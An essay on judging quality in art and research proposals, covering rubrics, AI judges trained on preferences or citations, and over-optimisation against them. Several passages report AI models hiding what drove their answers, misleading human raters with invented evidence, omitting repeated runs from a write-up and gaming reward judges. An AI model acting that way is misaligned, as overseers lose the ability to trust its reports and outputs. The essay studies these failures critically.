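Giovanni Morelli, a nineteenth-century Italian connoisseur, based his attributions of paintings on details such as ears and fingernails. He reasoned that a painter thinks hard about a face or a gesture, which pupils and copyists also study, but draws an earlobe mostly from habit. Morelli published drawings of the ears and hands typical of various Renaissance painters so that others could check his attributions. His best-known success was attributing to Giorgione a sleeping Venus in Dresden that the museum had catalogued as a copy after Titian.

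The usual objection to publishing criteria is that forgers can learn to meet them. Publishing a paper about chicks' anatomy doesn't change that anatomy, but a forger can use Morelli's book to practise painting ears like Giorgione's. Suppose that 90 per cent of genuine works have the right kind of ear, and that 5 per cent of forgeries have it by luck. A match then multiplies the odds that a work is genuine by 90/5, or 18. If forgers study the book and 75 per cent of their pictures now have the right ear, a match multiplies the odds by only 1.2, so Morelli's description is not much use for catching forgers even though it is still accurate.

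Ears are still useful evidence for some pictures, though. A copyist who died in 1700 can't have read Morelli, so if a picture is certainly that old, its ears are as informative as they were before he published, unless the copyist was a pupil who had learned to draw ears from the master. Similarly, if the foundation publishes its criteria for research proposals, applicants and any AI systems that help them will tailor their proposals to them. The officer can still apply the criteria to proposals written before she published them, and she may learn more about the criteria that way than from next year's applications.

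### Reasons that come afterwards

A connoisseur who starts from an overall impression may justify his verdict by pointing to a detail, such as an ear, that had little to do with it. He may not know this. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argue that people often can't observe what caused their own judgments. When asked why they made a judgment, they name a cause that seems plausible.

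In one of their studies, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked directly whether it could have influenced them, virtually everyone said no.

Another study suggests that people may arrive at such reasons by guessing. Students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some read a version without a passage about the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving they found the scene, but 86 per cent of those who had read the passage said that it added to the effect. Students who hadn't read it predicted almost exactly the same effect. The readers apparently knew no more about how the passage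 had affected them than students who hadn't read it.

Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong about their reasons, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also think people are often right about their reasons when the real cause is obvious. The stockings were an extreme case, because they did not differ in quality.

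This matters less if the officer only wants to know about the proposals. If her colleague says he prefers A because B's sample is too small, she can check the sample herself, even if something else put him off. But if she plans to trust him on the next fifty proposals, she needs to know how he judges, and his reasons are much weaker evidence of that.

### Whether giving reasons spoils the verdict

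Asking for reasons might also do harm, if people change their verdicts to fit the reasons they can find. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students rate strawberry jams. Some first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. According to the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract from a sceptical book on the subject, the ratings of students who gave no reasons correlated at 0.55 with those of trained tasters, compared with only 0.11 for students who gave reasons. Wilson and Schooler think that writing drew the students' attention to the wrong criteria. Chunkiness, for example, is easy to write about even if it has little to do with how good a jam tastes.

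There is some doubt about this because most of the students tasted all five jams before writing anything, so they may have mixed them up. In an early version of the study, five people wrote their reasons after tasting each jam and agreed with the experts more closely, but that is too few people to settle much.

It isn't clear why students should like the jam that experts like. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) concede this in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* and use a better standard, the students' own later opinion. They let 43 students choose a poster to take home. Of the 21 who hadn't given reasons, 20 took a Monet or a Van Gogh, while 8 of the 22 who had given reasons took a humorous poster. About three and a half weeks later, the students who had given reasons were less satisfied with their choices than the others. The study is small, but it doesn't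 require anyone to decide whose taste is right, because the students seem to have gone back to their own earlier preferences.

Later experiments don't support a general rule against giving reasons. McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, found that reasoning made people worse at an intuitive task and better at an analytic one. In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, having to justify a judgment changed only how confident people felt. In a related effect, describing a face makes it harder to recognise, but the effect shrank when other laboratories repeated the experiment. In the original study, people who described a bank robber were 25 per cent worse at picking him out. Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report*, found a drop of 4 per cent when people described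 him straight away and 16 per cent when they waited twenty minutes.

Training may explain some of these differences. Melcher and Schooler (1996), in *The Misremembrance of Wines Past*, asked 107 adults to taste a red wine, then either describe it or do a crossword, and then find the same wine among four. On the first attempt, describing the wine impaired recognition only in regular drinkers with no formal training. A possible explanation is that novices had little tasting skill to disrupt, while experts had the vocabulary to describe what they tasted. The effect disappeared on a second attempt, so it seems fragile. But if this explanation is right, putting a judgment into words is most likely to impair it in people who have good taste and have never had to talk about it, which may include some of the best judges of research.

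The officer can avoid most of the problem by asking her colleague which proposal he prefers before asking him why. If writing out his reasons changes his mind, she'll have both verdicts and can ask what changed.

### How a rubric becomes a training signal

AI developers have a more practical motive for writing criteria down. With a rubric, a model can grade thousands of answers that no human has time to read. Let c be 1 if an answer meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and let w be the criterion's weight. Then:

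Score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Suppose a developer is training a model to write research proposals, and the model has written three drafts in response to one request.

| Criterion | Weight | Draft 1 | Draft 2 | Draft 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks a question that an experiment could answer | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compares the new method with the best existing one | 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
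| Cites the most relevant earlier work | 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Has a budget that covers the work | 1 | Yes | No | No |
| States what result would count as failure | 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Score | 10 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Draft 1 earns 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 8 of the 10 points, a score of 0.8. In one common training method, the developer subtracts the average score, here 0.7, from each draft's score and adjusts the model so that drafts above the average become more likely and those below it less likely. Drafts 1 and 2 are each 0.1 above the average, and Draft 3 is 0.2 below it. All three drafts ask a testable question, so that criterion doesn't affect the comparison, despite its large weight.

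Now suppose Draft 1 contains an idea that could open up a new field and Draft 2 is competent but dull. Both scored 0.8, so training reinforces them equally. The model won't learn the difference a good programme officer would care about most, even from more drafts, as long as the rubric leaves it out.

Rubrics can still improve on a judge's unaided impression. *Rubrics as Rewards*, a 2025 paper from the data company Scale AI, reported that training a model on such checklists worked better than training it on a judge model's single overall score. The gain was up to 31 per cent on HealthBench, a test built from medical conversations, and up to 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. HealthBench is itself scored with rubrics written by doctors, so some of the larger gain may come from the model learning to satisfy checklists.

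The researchers also had the judge model use the whole checklist to give one overall mark, which generally worked better than adding up the item scores. This suggests that an answer's quality depended partly on how its parts fitted together, which a sum can't represent.

### Rating arguments when nobody knows the answer

Medical answers can be wrong in ways that doctors recognise, but in philosophy, and in much thinking about future AI, there is often no accessible right answer and no agreed method for finding one. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) calls such questions conceptual and proposes rating the arguments rather than the conclusions. Nobody can verify whether utilitarianism is the correct moral theory, but its supporters and critics might agree that the trolley problem is a more central objection to it than puzzles about infinite amounts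 of happiness.

Each item in the dataset pairs a text that takes a position with an argument against it. Experts rate the argument from 0 to 1 on several criteria, including centrality, which is how much of the position would fail if the claims under attack were false, and strength, which is how far the argument succeeds in refuting those claims. They also rate correctness, clarity, focus on a single issue and "dead weight" (material that contributes nothing), and give an overall rating.

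Centrality times strength measures how far an argument refutes the whole position. In one of the rubric's examples, the position holds that X and Y are independent, each is 50 per cent likely, and either would make Z true, so Z is 75 per cent likely. Refuting X completely would lower Z to 50 per cent, a fall of one third, so an attack on X has a centrality of about 1/3. An argument that only halves the probability of X has a strength of 0.5, so the product is 1/6. This matches the effect on Z, which falls by one sixth, from 75 to 62.5 per cent.

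The experts found it useful to consider centrality and strength separately, but they often couldn't agree on how to divide the credit between them. Suppose someone attacks a voting system for failing a test that isn't really important. One rater may see a failed attack on something central, while another sees a successful attack on something trivial. Cooper and colleagues gave up trying to resolve such differences and compare only the products of centrality and strength. Experts can therefore share a judgment but disagree about its components, which is a reason not to read much into the separate lines of a rubric.

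*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the dataset, now called LMCA, had grown to 560 positions and 1,461 arguments, with 2,140 ratings. LMCA makes up 60 per cent of the index, and a model's score on it depends on how closely its ratings match the experts'. Another 20 per cent comes from 567 consistency checks, such as whether a model ever rates "A and B" as more probable than A alone, and the last 20 per cent from 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5, scored 73.6 on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is the maximum.

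A perfect judge wouldn't score 100 on LMCA, because the experts' ratings contain noise. Cooper and colleagues estimate from the experts' disagreements that ideal ratings would score about 85. If the other two parts can reach 100, the ceiling for the index is 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100). A model that scored 95 on LMCA would therefore probably have learned to predict the raters' mistakes and personal leanings, especially those of Emery Cooper, who rated all but 16 of the arguments.

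The ceiling also doesn't account for mistakes that all the raters share. They worked from one rubric and spent many hours discussing their ratings, so they may have come to make some of the same mistakes. A model could also have done fairly well by using style to recognise who wrote each argument. In the 2025 version, the long arguments the team wrote were almost always strong, while those written by models were disproportionately weak.

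### Where the experts still disagreed

To test the ratings, four experts independently rated the same 52 arguments, two others rated some of them, and the group then discussed the results in seven to eight hours of meetings. They settled the vast majority of their large disagreements, many of which came from reading a text differently or from different views about how much detail a refutation needs. Rating arguments is meant to let people agree on an argument's strength even if they disagree about its conclusion, and in one case the experts largely did so despite holding opposite views about whether the conclusion was correct.

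One of the three large remaining disagreements concerned a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The argument against it was that people have a right to choose where they live. Four experts all gave this argument full marks for centrality and for sticking to one issue, and agreed that it contained no dead weight. But their ratings for strength ran from 0.2 to 0.7, and their overall ratings from 0.13 to 0.70. They disagreed about whether anyone who supported the proposal would already have taken this objection into account. The rubric had narrowed the disagreement to one criterion, but settling it took as much judgment as before.

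Something similar happened when a model used the rubric. One position in the dataset claims to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone:

- Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
- All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
- So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

A critic mistakenly objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and the moral claim comes in with the second premise, as a better critic in the dataset points out. Three experts gave the mistaken objection overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9.

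Cooper and colleagues measure the distance between a model's ratings and an expert's with a weighted sum:

Distance = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × correctness + 0.1 × clarity + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue

Each term represents the gap between the two ratings. Opus 4's ratings differed from Cooper's by 0.9 on the overall rating, 0.9 on the product and 1.0 on correctness. They matched the experts' exactly on the other four criteria (centrality, clarity, dead weight and single issue). The distance is therefore 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10, or 0.73. Opus 4's average distance across the dataset was 0.24.

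Opus 4 went through the rubric in order and wrote a sensible-sounding paragraph under every heading. It praised the critic for noticing that the first premise "smuggles in" moral content. An officer who saw only this assessment, with its seven scores and a reason for each, might well have found it more convincing than an expert's zero with no explanation. Opus 4 is old by late-2026 standards, and newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind, but a detailed assessment will still look thorough when the one judgment that matters is wrong.

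### Whether a model's reasons explain its answer

Opus 4's paragraphs at least seem to show where it went wrong, but that is useful only if the written reasoning helped produce the verdict. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, researchers at Anthropic tested this in 2025 much as Nisbett and Wilson had tested shoppers. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was A. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 39 per cent.

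They also trained models in settings that rewarded following a planted hint to a wrong answer. The models learned to follow the hints more than 99 per cent of the time, but in most of these settings they mentioned the hints less than 2 per cent of the time. Some wrote elaborate justifications of the wrong answer instead.

Developers have replaced these models several times since, so the figures for current ones may be quite different, but the problem remains. In Epoch AI's 2026 test, GPT-5.6 Sol got good scores through repeated runs but left those runs out of its write-up. When Baig and colleagues reversed the order of two proposals, some models' preferences shifted considerably. Those models probably didn't give the order as their reason.

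Written reasoning is arguably more trustworthy when a model needs it to reach the answer. If a problem takes twenty intermediate steps, the model can't easily solve it without them, so the steps it writes down probably contributed to the answer. But a model may need no steps to prefer A over B. It may form the preference immediately and then write a justification, which makes taste one of the worst areas in which to rely on a model's explanation of its own decisions.

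Evidence on whether reasoning improves such judgments is mixed. Cooper and colleagues found in 2025 that models built or set to reason at length were hardly any better at ranking arguments. Claude Opus 4.1 did slightly better with the extra reasoning and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly worse, but neither difference was clear. The researchers guess that developers had trained this reasoning mostly on mathematics and programming, and that it didn't carry over. Fable 5's improvement on TASTE at higher reasoning settings suggests this may have changed, though 92 pairs are too few to be sure.

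The officer would do better to test an AI system than to ask it for its reasons. She can swap the names of the two universities, or have someone rewrite A's confident opening in plainer language, and run the comparison again. If the recommendation flips after the universities are swapped, prestige was part of the cause, regardless of what the system wrote about methodology.

She should still read the system's reasons, for the same purpose as she reads her colleague's. If the system writes that B's preliminary data come from only nine patients, she can count the patients.

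### What a high score can hide

A rubric works best on faults that people miss through haste or ignorance, which don't take much taste to catch. For example, a reviewer who has to answer "Does the proposal compare its method with the best existing one?" is less likely to overlook a missing comparison.

When reviewers disagree about how much novelty or tractability should count, a rubric hides the disagreement without resolving it. If proposal A is more novel and proposal B is more likely to work, whoever set the weights effectively chose between them, perhaps months before either arrived. The officer can check how much the weights matter by recalculating both scores with other weights she considers reasonable. If A wins under some of them and B under others, the scores aren't a reason to prefer either.

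Adding up points also lets good features make up for a fatal flaw. If A's central assumption is false, A might lose three points out of ten and still beat a sound proposal with a careless budget. Cooper and colleagues avoid one version of this problem by multiplying an argument's strength by its centrality. An argument that completely refutes an irrelevant claim has a strength of 1 and a centrality of 0, so it scores 0, where an average would give it 0.5. A foundation could similarly require every proposal to meet a few criteria and use points only for the rest.

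A quality that nobody wrote down is the hardest to notice, but the officer can look for one by taking pairs of old proposals with the same rubric score and asking several experienced reviewers which of each pair is better. The reviewers should judge separately, without seeing the scores. If they agree no more often than chance, either the rubric already covers the standards they share or the pairs are too close to call. If they agree well above chance, they are responding to something the rubric leaves out. They may not be able to tell her what it is, but they might be able to circle where it appears in a proposal, as Carlson did with his photographs.

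## Training AI judges of taste and optimising against them

Reviewers can choose between two proposals even when they can't point to specific strengths or flaws in either. A developer can train an AI judge on thousands of these choices, and the judge can then rate far more proposals than the reviewers have time to read.

### From choices to scores

Suppose the foundation has records of 5,000 occasions on which an experienced officer preferred one proposal to another. The developer wants a model that reads a proposal and gives it a score, so that proposals with higher scores tend to be the ones she chose. The Bradley-Terry formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns two scores into a prediction:

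Chance that she prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(B's score − A's score))

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. It rises to 73 per cent if A leads by 1 point, 88 per cent if A leads by 2, and 95 per cent if A leads by 3.

The model's first scores are arbitrary. Training goes through the recorded choices and, after each one, raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's in proportion to the probability the formula had given the loser. If the formula gave A an 88 per cent chance, the correction is proportional to 0.12 if the officer chose A and 0.88 if she chose B. Each correction changes the weights of the neural network that computes scores from the text, so it also changes the scores of other proposals with similar features. This lets the model score proposals that nobody has compared with anything.

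The formula's predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 points to every score changes nothing. The scores can therefore rank the proposals in a funding round but can't show that any of them deserves money. The formula also puts everyone's choices on one scale. If half of a foundation's officers always choose the novel proposal and half always choose the safe one, novel and safe proposals end up with equal scores, just as they would if every officer had tossed a coin.

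### Learning from citations

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used a much larger record of choices. They paired scientific papers from the same subfield and about the same date, and labelled the more cited paper as better. They kept a pair only if the lead was at least 8 citations and at least 30 per cent of the higher count. This gave 720,341 pairs, 83 per cent of them in physics.

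Their judge compares papers directly, without Bradley-Terry scores. It reads the titles and abstracts of two papers, writes out some reasoning, and picks one paper. Training gives a reward of 1 for a correct pick and 0 for a wrong one, and makes whatever the judge wrote before a correct pick more likely in future.

Training raised the score of a model with 30 billion parameters (adjustable weights) from 69.7 to 82.7 per cent on 1,000 new pairs of papers. Tong and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and counted an answer only if it was right both times, so random guessing would score 25 per cent. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to ignore the order. The smallest model began at 5.3 per cent, far below guessing, and finished at 61.9. The test pairs were also fairly easy, because the better paper had at least twice as many citations as the other, and at least 32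 more. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general-purpose model without this training, scored 81.6 per cent, and the one-point gap could be due to chance.

The judge did just as well on papers from 2025, published after the period its training labels covered. It scored 83.1 per cent, compared with 71.7 before training. It also improved when both papers in a pair came from the same computer scientist, so it wasn't only recognising famous people's work. On 160 pairs of biology preprints, its score rose less, from 65.0 to 70.6.

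These results are good evidence that a model can learn cues to future citations from titles and abstracts, but weaker evidence about long-term importance. Tong and colleagues counted the 2025 papers' citations in July 2026, so the test favoured papers that became popular quickly, and they acknowledge that some influential papers attract few citations at first. A high score on this test, like the matches that Zhong and colleagues counted, shows skill at forecasting what a field will take up.

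### Ideas written for the judge

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller judge, with 4 billion parameters, to train a second model to propose research. This judge had scored 77.3 per cent on the main test. Given a highly cited paper, the second model proposed eight follow-up studies, each with a title and abstract. The judge compared all 28 pairs, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. Training made the model more likely to produce the kinds of idea that won.

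The trained model's ideas beat those of its untrained version for 81.5 per cent of 200 papers. Three other AI models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) picked the winners by majority vote, judging which idea would collect more citations. No human expert scored the ideas for this result, and nobody carried any of them out.

Tong and colleagues defend the panel by pointing out that it was right about 84.4 per cent of their pairs of real papers. But the abstracts of those papers described work that researchers had done. One of the AI-written abstracts reports "empirical validation" of its method in mathematics, coding and science, though nobody had tested the method. A panel that has learned to predict citations from impressive results can't detect that these results are invented. Si and colleagues' reviewers made a similar mistake when they assumed that the untested ideas they were rating would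 work.

When Tong and colleagues repeated the training with a judge that had never learned from citations, the resulting ideas still won 73.0 per cent of the time. Training the judge on citations added 8.5 points, so most of the improvement seems to come from training with an AI judge, whether or not it has learned from citations.

### Learning from journals and from one person

Gong and colleagues object to using citations as a label because they build up over years and depend on the authors' networks and the journal's prestige. They trained their judges on the tier of the journal that accepted each paper, which records a decision made by editors. Each judge reads a short pitch containing only the research question and the theory behind it, then names one of four tiers. They used about 2,000 to 5,600 training examples in each of eight social sciences.

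Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The best judge's score in each field ranged from 55.0 per cent in public administration to 85.5 per cent in psychology. In management, the best judge scored 59.2 per cent. A majority vote of the 48 editors scored 41.6 per cent, and eleven leading AI models without this training averaged 31.1 per cent.

The comparison with the editors favours the judge, because it was trained on 4,479 pitches labelled according to the researchers' own list of journal tiers, and the editors had seen no labelled pitches. Before training, one of the models did no better than guessing when it sorted pitches into the four tiers, but it chose the better of two pitches 76.0 per cent of the time. After training, it chose the better one 84.3 per cent of the time. Apparently the model could already distinguish better ideas from worse ones fairly well, and much of what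 it learned was where the boundaries between tiers lay.

Those boundaries also change over time. A judge trained on papers from 2015 to 2020 put about 50 per cent more recent pitches in the top tier than belonged there, probably because competition for the best journals has increased. A foundation that trained a judge on its old decisions could find it too generous for the same reason.

Citations and journals record what a community preferred. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to learn the taste of one researcher at a time. Their system rates each proposal on six criteria, including novelty, generality and depth, and starts with weights that represent the field as a whole. It then adjusts the weights to fit 15 choices by one person and adds rules for cases where fixed weights fail. To compare two proposals,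 it adds up the weighted differences between their ratings and uses the same S-shaped function as Bradley-Terry to convert the total into the probability that this person prefers the first.

Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each supplied 15 choices for fitting a personal model and 10 for testing it. With more weight on confident choices, the personal models scored 0.693, compared with 0.680 for the model of the whole field. With only 70 test choices in total, that difference is equivalent to about one choice.

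Two researchers judged the same ten pairs of proposals and made opposite choices on five. A judge that applies the same scale to both researchers must be wrong about one of them each time they disagree. The personal models predicted both researchers' choices correctly on three of the five. But over all ten pairs, the number of correct predictions rose from 4 to 8 for one researcher and fell from 7 to 6 for the other, so 15 choices may not be enough to personalise a model reliably.

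A model of the programme officer's own taste could save her a lot of reading, but it would share her weaknesses and so be a poor check on her.

### What selection does to errors

A judge that works well on ordinary proposals may work badly on proposals written to please it. Even simple selection makes its scores less trustworthy. Suppose an AI system writes 100 proposals and the foundation takes the one with the highest score, where each score is the proposal's true quality plus an error. If quality and error are independent and both follow a bell curve, then on average:

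Share of the winner's lead due to error = variance of error / (variance of quality + variance of error)

Error accounts for half of the winning proposal's lead over the average proposal when quality and error have equal variance, and for nine tenths when error has nine times the variance of quality.

The best of 100 draws from a bell curve is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a perfect judge would find a proposal about 2.5 standard deviations of quality better than average. If the judge's error has the same variance as quality, the winning score is about 3.5 of these units above average, but the proposal is only about 1.8 units better. If the error has nine times the variance of quality, the score is about 7.9 units above average and the proposal about 0.8. The officer should expect the winner to be worse than its score, even if the judge has no bias.

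The proposal the judge picks is still better than average, and searching through more proposals still helps. If the judge's errors vary as much as the proposals' true quality, the winner of 10,000 proposals would be about 2.7 units better than average. Some errors do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a judge that overrates everything by the same amount and so picks the same winner as a perfect judge.

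Selection becomes harmful when the judge greatly overrates one kind of output. In an example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a system writes three kinds of proposal, and the judge's score is 60 per cent quality and 40 per cent polish, which is unrelated to quality.

| Kind of proposal | How often the system writes it | Quality | Polish | Score |
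|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.42 |
| Polished but weak | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The judge gives its highest score to the worst kind of proposal, so that kind wins whenever it appears. The judge would still look excellent if tested on a random sample, because its scores have a 0.91 correlation with quality in the system's ordinary output.

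| Proposals written | Chance that a polished but weak one wins | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 33% | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.63 | 0.45 |

Choosing the proposal that the judge scores highest out of five improves quality, but the highest scorer out of 100 is worse on average than a proposal picked at random, even though its score is higher. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Training a model against the judge has a similar effect to choosing from very many proposals, because it makes whatever scores well more common.

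*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) measured how a judge's accuracy changed as a model was optimised against it. The researchers trained a model to propose changes to how other language models are trained. Testing every proposal could have cost over $16 million, so they used GPT-6 Sol as a judge. It read the results of 100 earlier experiments and predicted how much each new proposal would help.

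Early in training, the judge picked the better of two proposals 72 per cent of the time. By the end, it did so only 37 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. The judge and its 100 records had stayed the same, but the proposals had changed. The judge predicted a clear improvement from one change to a family of models called NanoChat, but a real run showed clearly worse results. The share of NanoChat proposals with this change rose from 30 to 79 per cent.

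### A Vermeer made for an expert

Forgers optimise against human judges. In the 1930s the leading authority on Vermeer was Abraham Bredius, a Dutch art historian in his eighties. Nearly all of Vermeer's known pictures were quiet domestic scenes, but an early one showed Christ in the house of Martha and Mary. That picture encouraged scholars to think that Vermeer had studied Italian painting and might have made other religious works, and Bredius was keen to find one.

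Han van Meegeren, a painter whom Dutch critics had dismissed, forged a Vermeer to deceive the art historian Abraham Bredius. *The Supper at Emmaus* borrowed its composition from Caravaggio, who scholars suspected had influenced Vermeer. Van Meegeren painted it on a seventeenth-century canvas, mixed his pigments with a synthetic resin, baked the picture to harden it, and rolled it to crack the surface. In 1937 Bredius called it "the masterpiece of Johannes Vermeer of Delft", and a museum in Rotterdam acquired it for more than half a million guilders.

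The picture doesn't look much like Vermeer's interiors, which probably helped it deceive Bredius. He could have compared a fake interior with many real ones, but Van Meegeren had chosen to fake a mature religious Vermeer, a kind of picture Bredius had strong hopes of finding and almost no examples of. Two of the dealer Joseph Duveen's agents, who had no theory about Vermeer for the picture to confirm, also saw it in 1937 and reported to New York that it was a "rotten fake".

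Once Van Meegeren's forged Vermeer, *Emmaus*, hung in a museum, experts judged other paintings against it. His later forgeries were cruder and looked more like *Emmaus* than like any real Vermeer, but experts accepted them too. A developer who trains an AI judge on its own mistaken approvals can expect it to accept similar work, even when that work is worse.

Van Meegeren's forgeries came to light because he confessed, not because a connoisseur spotted them. One of the fakes had gone to the Nazi leader Hermann Göring, and in 1945 the Dutch authorities arrested van Meegeren for selling a national treasure to the enemy. He said he had painted it himself, and to convince them he painted another in the same style under guard. A commission led by the Belgian chemist Paul Coremans then found the synthetic resin in the paint, and a court convicted him of forgery in 1947. He had made his pictures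 to withstand the tests he expected, including rubbing the surface with alcohol, but not a chemical test for modern resin. Even after the conviction, at least one expert went on arguing that *Emmaus* was a real Vermeer.

### More persuasive without being more correct

People who rate AI answers for a living often have only a few minutes for each. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of training models on this kind of approval, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They compared models before and after the training on programming problems and questions about long texts, and asked people to check the answers within a time limit.

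The training made people more likely to approve the answers, but it didn't make the answers correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the questions about texts and 18 for the programs. The trained models defended wrong answers with selected or invented evidence and wrote programs that were harder to check. These models are old, and the effect could be larger or smaller in current ones. The effect could be measured because every task had a known answer. If the models had been recommending research proposals, approval could have risen just as much, and there would have been no answer key to check it against.

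Automatic scores can have the same effect. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained to answer legal questions using an automatic score rather than human approval. Of 320 test questions, the model got 141 wrong after training that it had got right before, and only 4 right that it had got wrong, so its accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. Its answers also became about 86 words longer, with many more citations and much more legal jargon, so a client who knew no law might well have thought the model had improved.

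AI judges can also be persuaded. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) tested whether language models would abandon an answer when a user argued against it. Objections with more reasoning worked better, whether or not the reasoning was correct. Casually confident objections were the most persuasive, changing the model's answer 84.5 per cent of the time, but they were among the least likely to correct a wrong answer. However, the models gave up correct answers less readily than incorrect ones, so they weren't agreeing blindly.

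The paper recommends asking the model to evaluate both positions in a new session. The programme officer can do this if she disagrees with the model's recommendation of A. If she instead argues for B until the model concedes, she learns mainly that it changes its answer under pressure, and little about whether B is better.

### Fresh labels

The most direct remedy is to keep checking the judge on the outputs it now has to rate. In a second version of their experiment, Lin and colleagues paused the training several times, ran the proposals that the judge currently rated highest, and added the real results to its records. This judge was 61 per cent accurate at the end, compared with 37 per cent for the judge whose records stayed fixed. After the first round of checks, the share of NanoChat proposals with the overrated change fell to 8 per cent.

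When they instead ran the same number of proposals chosen at random, the final model's proposals produced an average improvement only about two thirds as large. Overrated proposals collect at the top of the ranking, as they do in the table of 100 proposals, so a random sample can easily miss them. A foundation that audits its AI by rereading a random selection of ratings will spend most of its effort on proposals it was never going to fund. The foundation still needs another method to find good proposals that the AI underrates, such as the lottery for rejected ones.

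Lin and colleagues could check a proposal by running an experiment, but a short story can't be checked that way. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained one small model to write stories and another to plan AI safety experiments, using a copy of each model as its judge. Claude Opus, a stronger model, stood in for the human expert. Training against the weak judges raised Opus's ratings at first, but the ratings began to fall within a few hundred steps. Even at the best stopping point, the gain was only 8 per cent for stories and 39 per cent for plans of the gain achieved when Opus itself graded every output.

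Retraining the judge on fresh comments from the expert recovered 80 to 100 per cent of the gain, using a twentieth to a third as many expert ratings. Written comments were much more useful than scores. A judge that learned only from the expert's scores went wrong within 200 steps of every update. Rewriting the judge's instructions as a better rubric recovered at most about 35 per cent of the gain, and further revisions added little.

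The expert was itself an AI, so these results show how closely a weak judge can follow a stronger one, but not whether the stronger one has good taste. If Opus overrates sentimental endings, the retrained judge will learn to overrate them too. A human expert would also pass on weaknesses, as the officer might pass on a liking for confident prose.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining a judge on new human feedback slows over-optimisation but helps less with each round. In research funding, the more serious obstacle is that the best labels are the results of the funded research, which take years to arrive.

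### Several judges

Averaging the scores of several judges can reduce the share of the winner's lead that comes from error. If the judges' errors are independent and each has nine times the variance of quality, averaging nine judges brings the error variance down to the variance of quality. Error then accounts for half of the winner's lead, compared with nine tenths when there is one judge.

The gain is much smaller if 4 of the 9 units of error variance come from a prejudice that all the judges share. Nine judges together would still have an error variance of about 4.6, so error would account for 82 per cent of the winner's lead. An unlimited number of judges would reduce that share only to 80 per cent.

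Gong and colleagues' results suggest that combining AI judges trained on the same records helps little. Averaging two of them improved accuracy by 3.5 points in economics but lowered it by 2 points in sociology, and combinations of three were always worse than the best single judge. It would be better to combine judges that learned from different evidence, for example one from citations, another from attempts to repeat published results, and a third from the opinions of people who use the research.

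A second judge may be most useful if nobody trains against it. The foundation could ask a colleague, or an unrelated AI system, to rate the top few proposals each year and keep those ratings from the developer and the applicants. If the main judge's scores for the winners keep rising while the private ratings fall, over-optimisation is a likely cause. The panel that rated the ideas in Tong and colleagues' study was separate from the judge used in training, which is better than reusing that judge. But both answered the same question about citations from the same kind of abstract, so they could easily have shared errors.

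### Stopping early

Developers can also limit how hard they optimise. In the example with polished proposals, choosing the best of five was better than choosing the best of 100. When developers train a model, they often reduce its reward as its outputs become less like the original model's. This keeps the outputs close to the kind of work the judge was tested on.

Knowing when to stop optimising is difficult because the judge's scores keep rising after quality has begun to fall. Ye and Benton found that this turning point varied widely between training runs, even with identical data, and they needed fresh ratings from the expert to find it. They also found that over-optimisation was hard to reverse.

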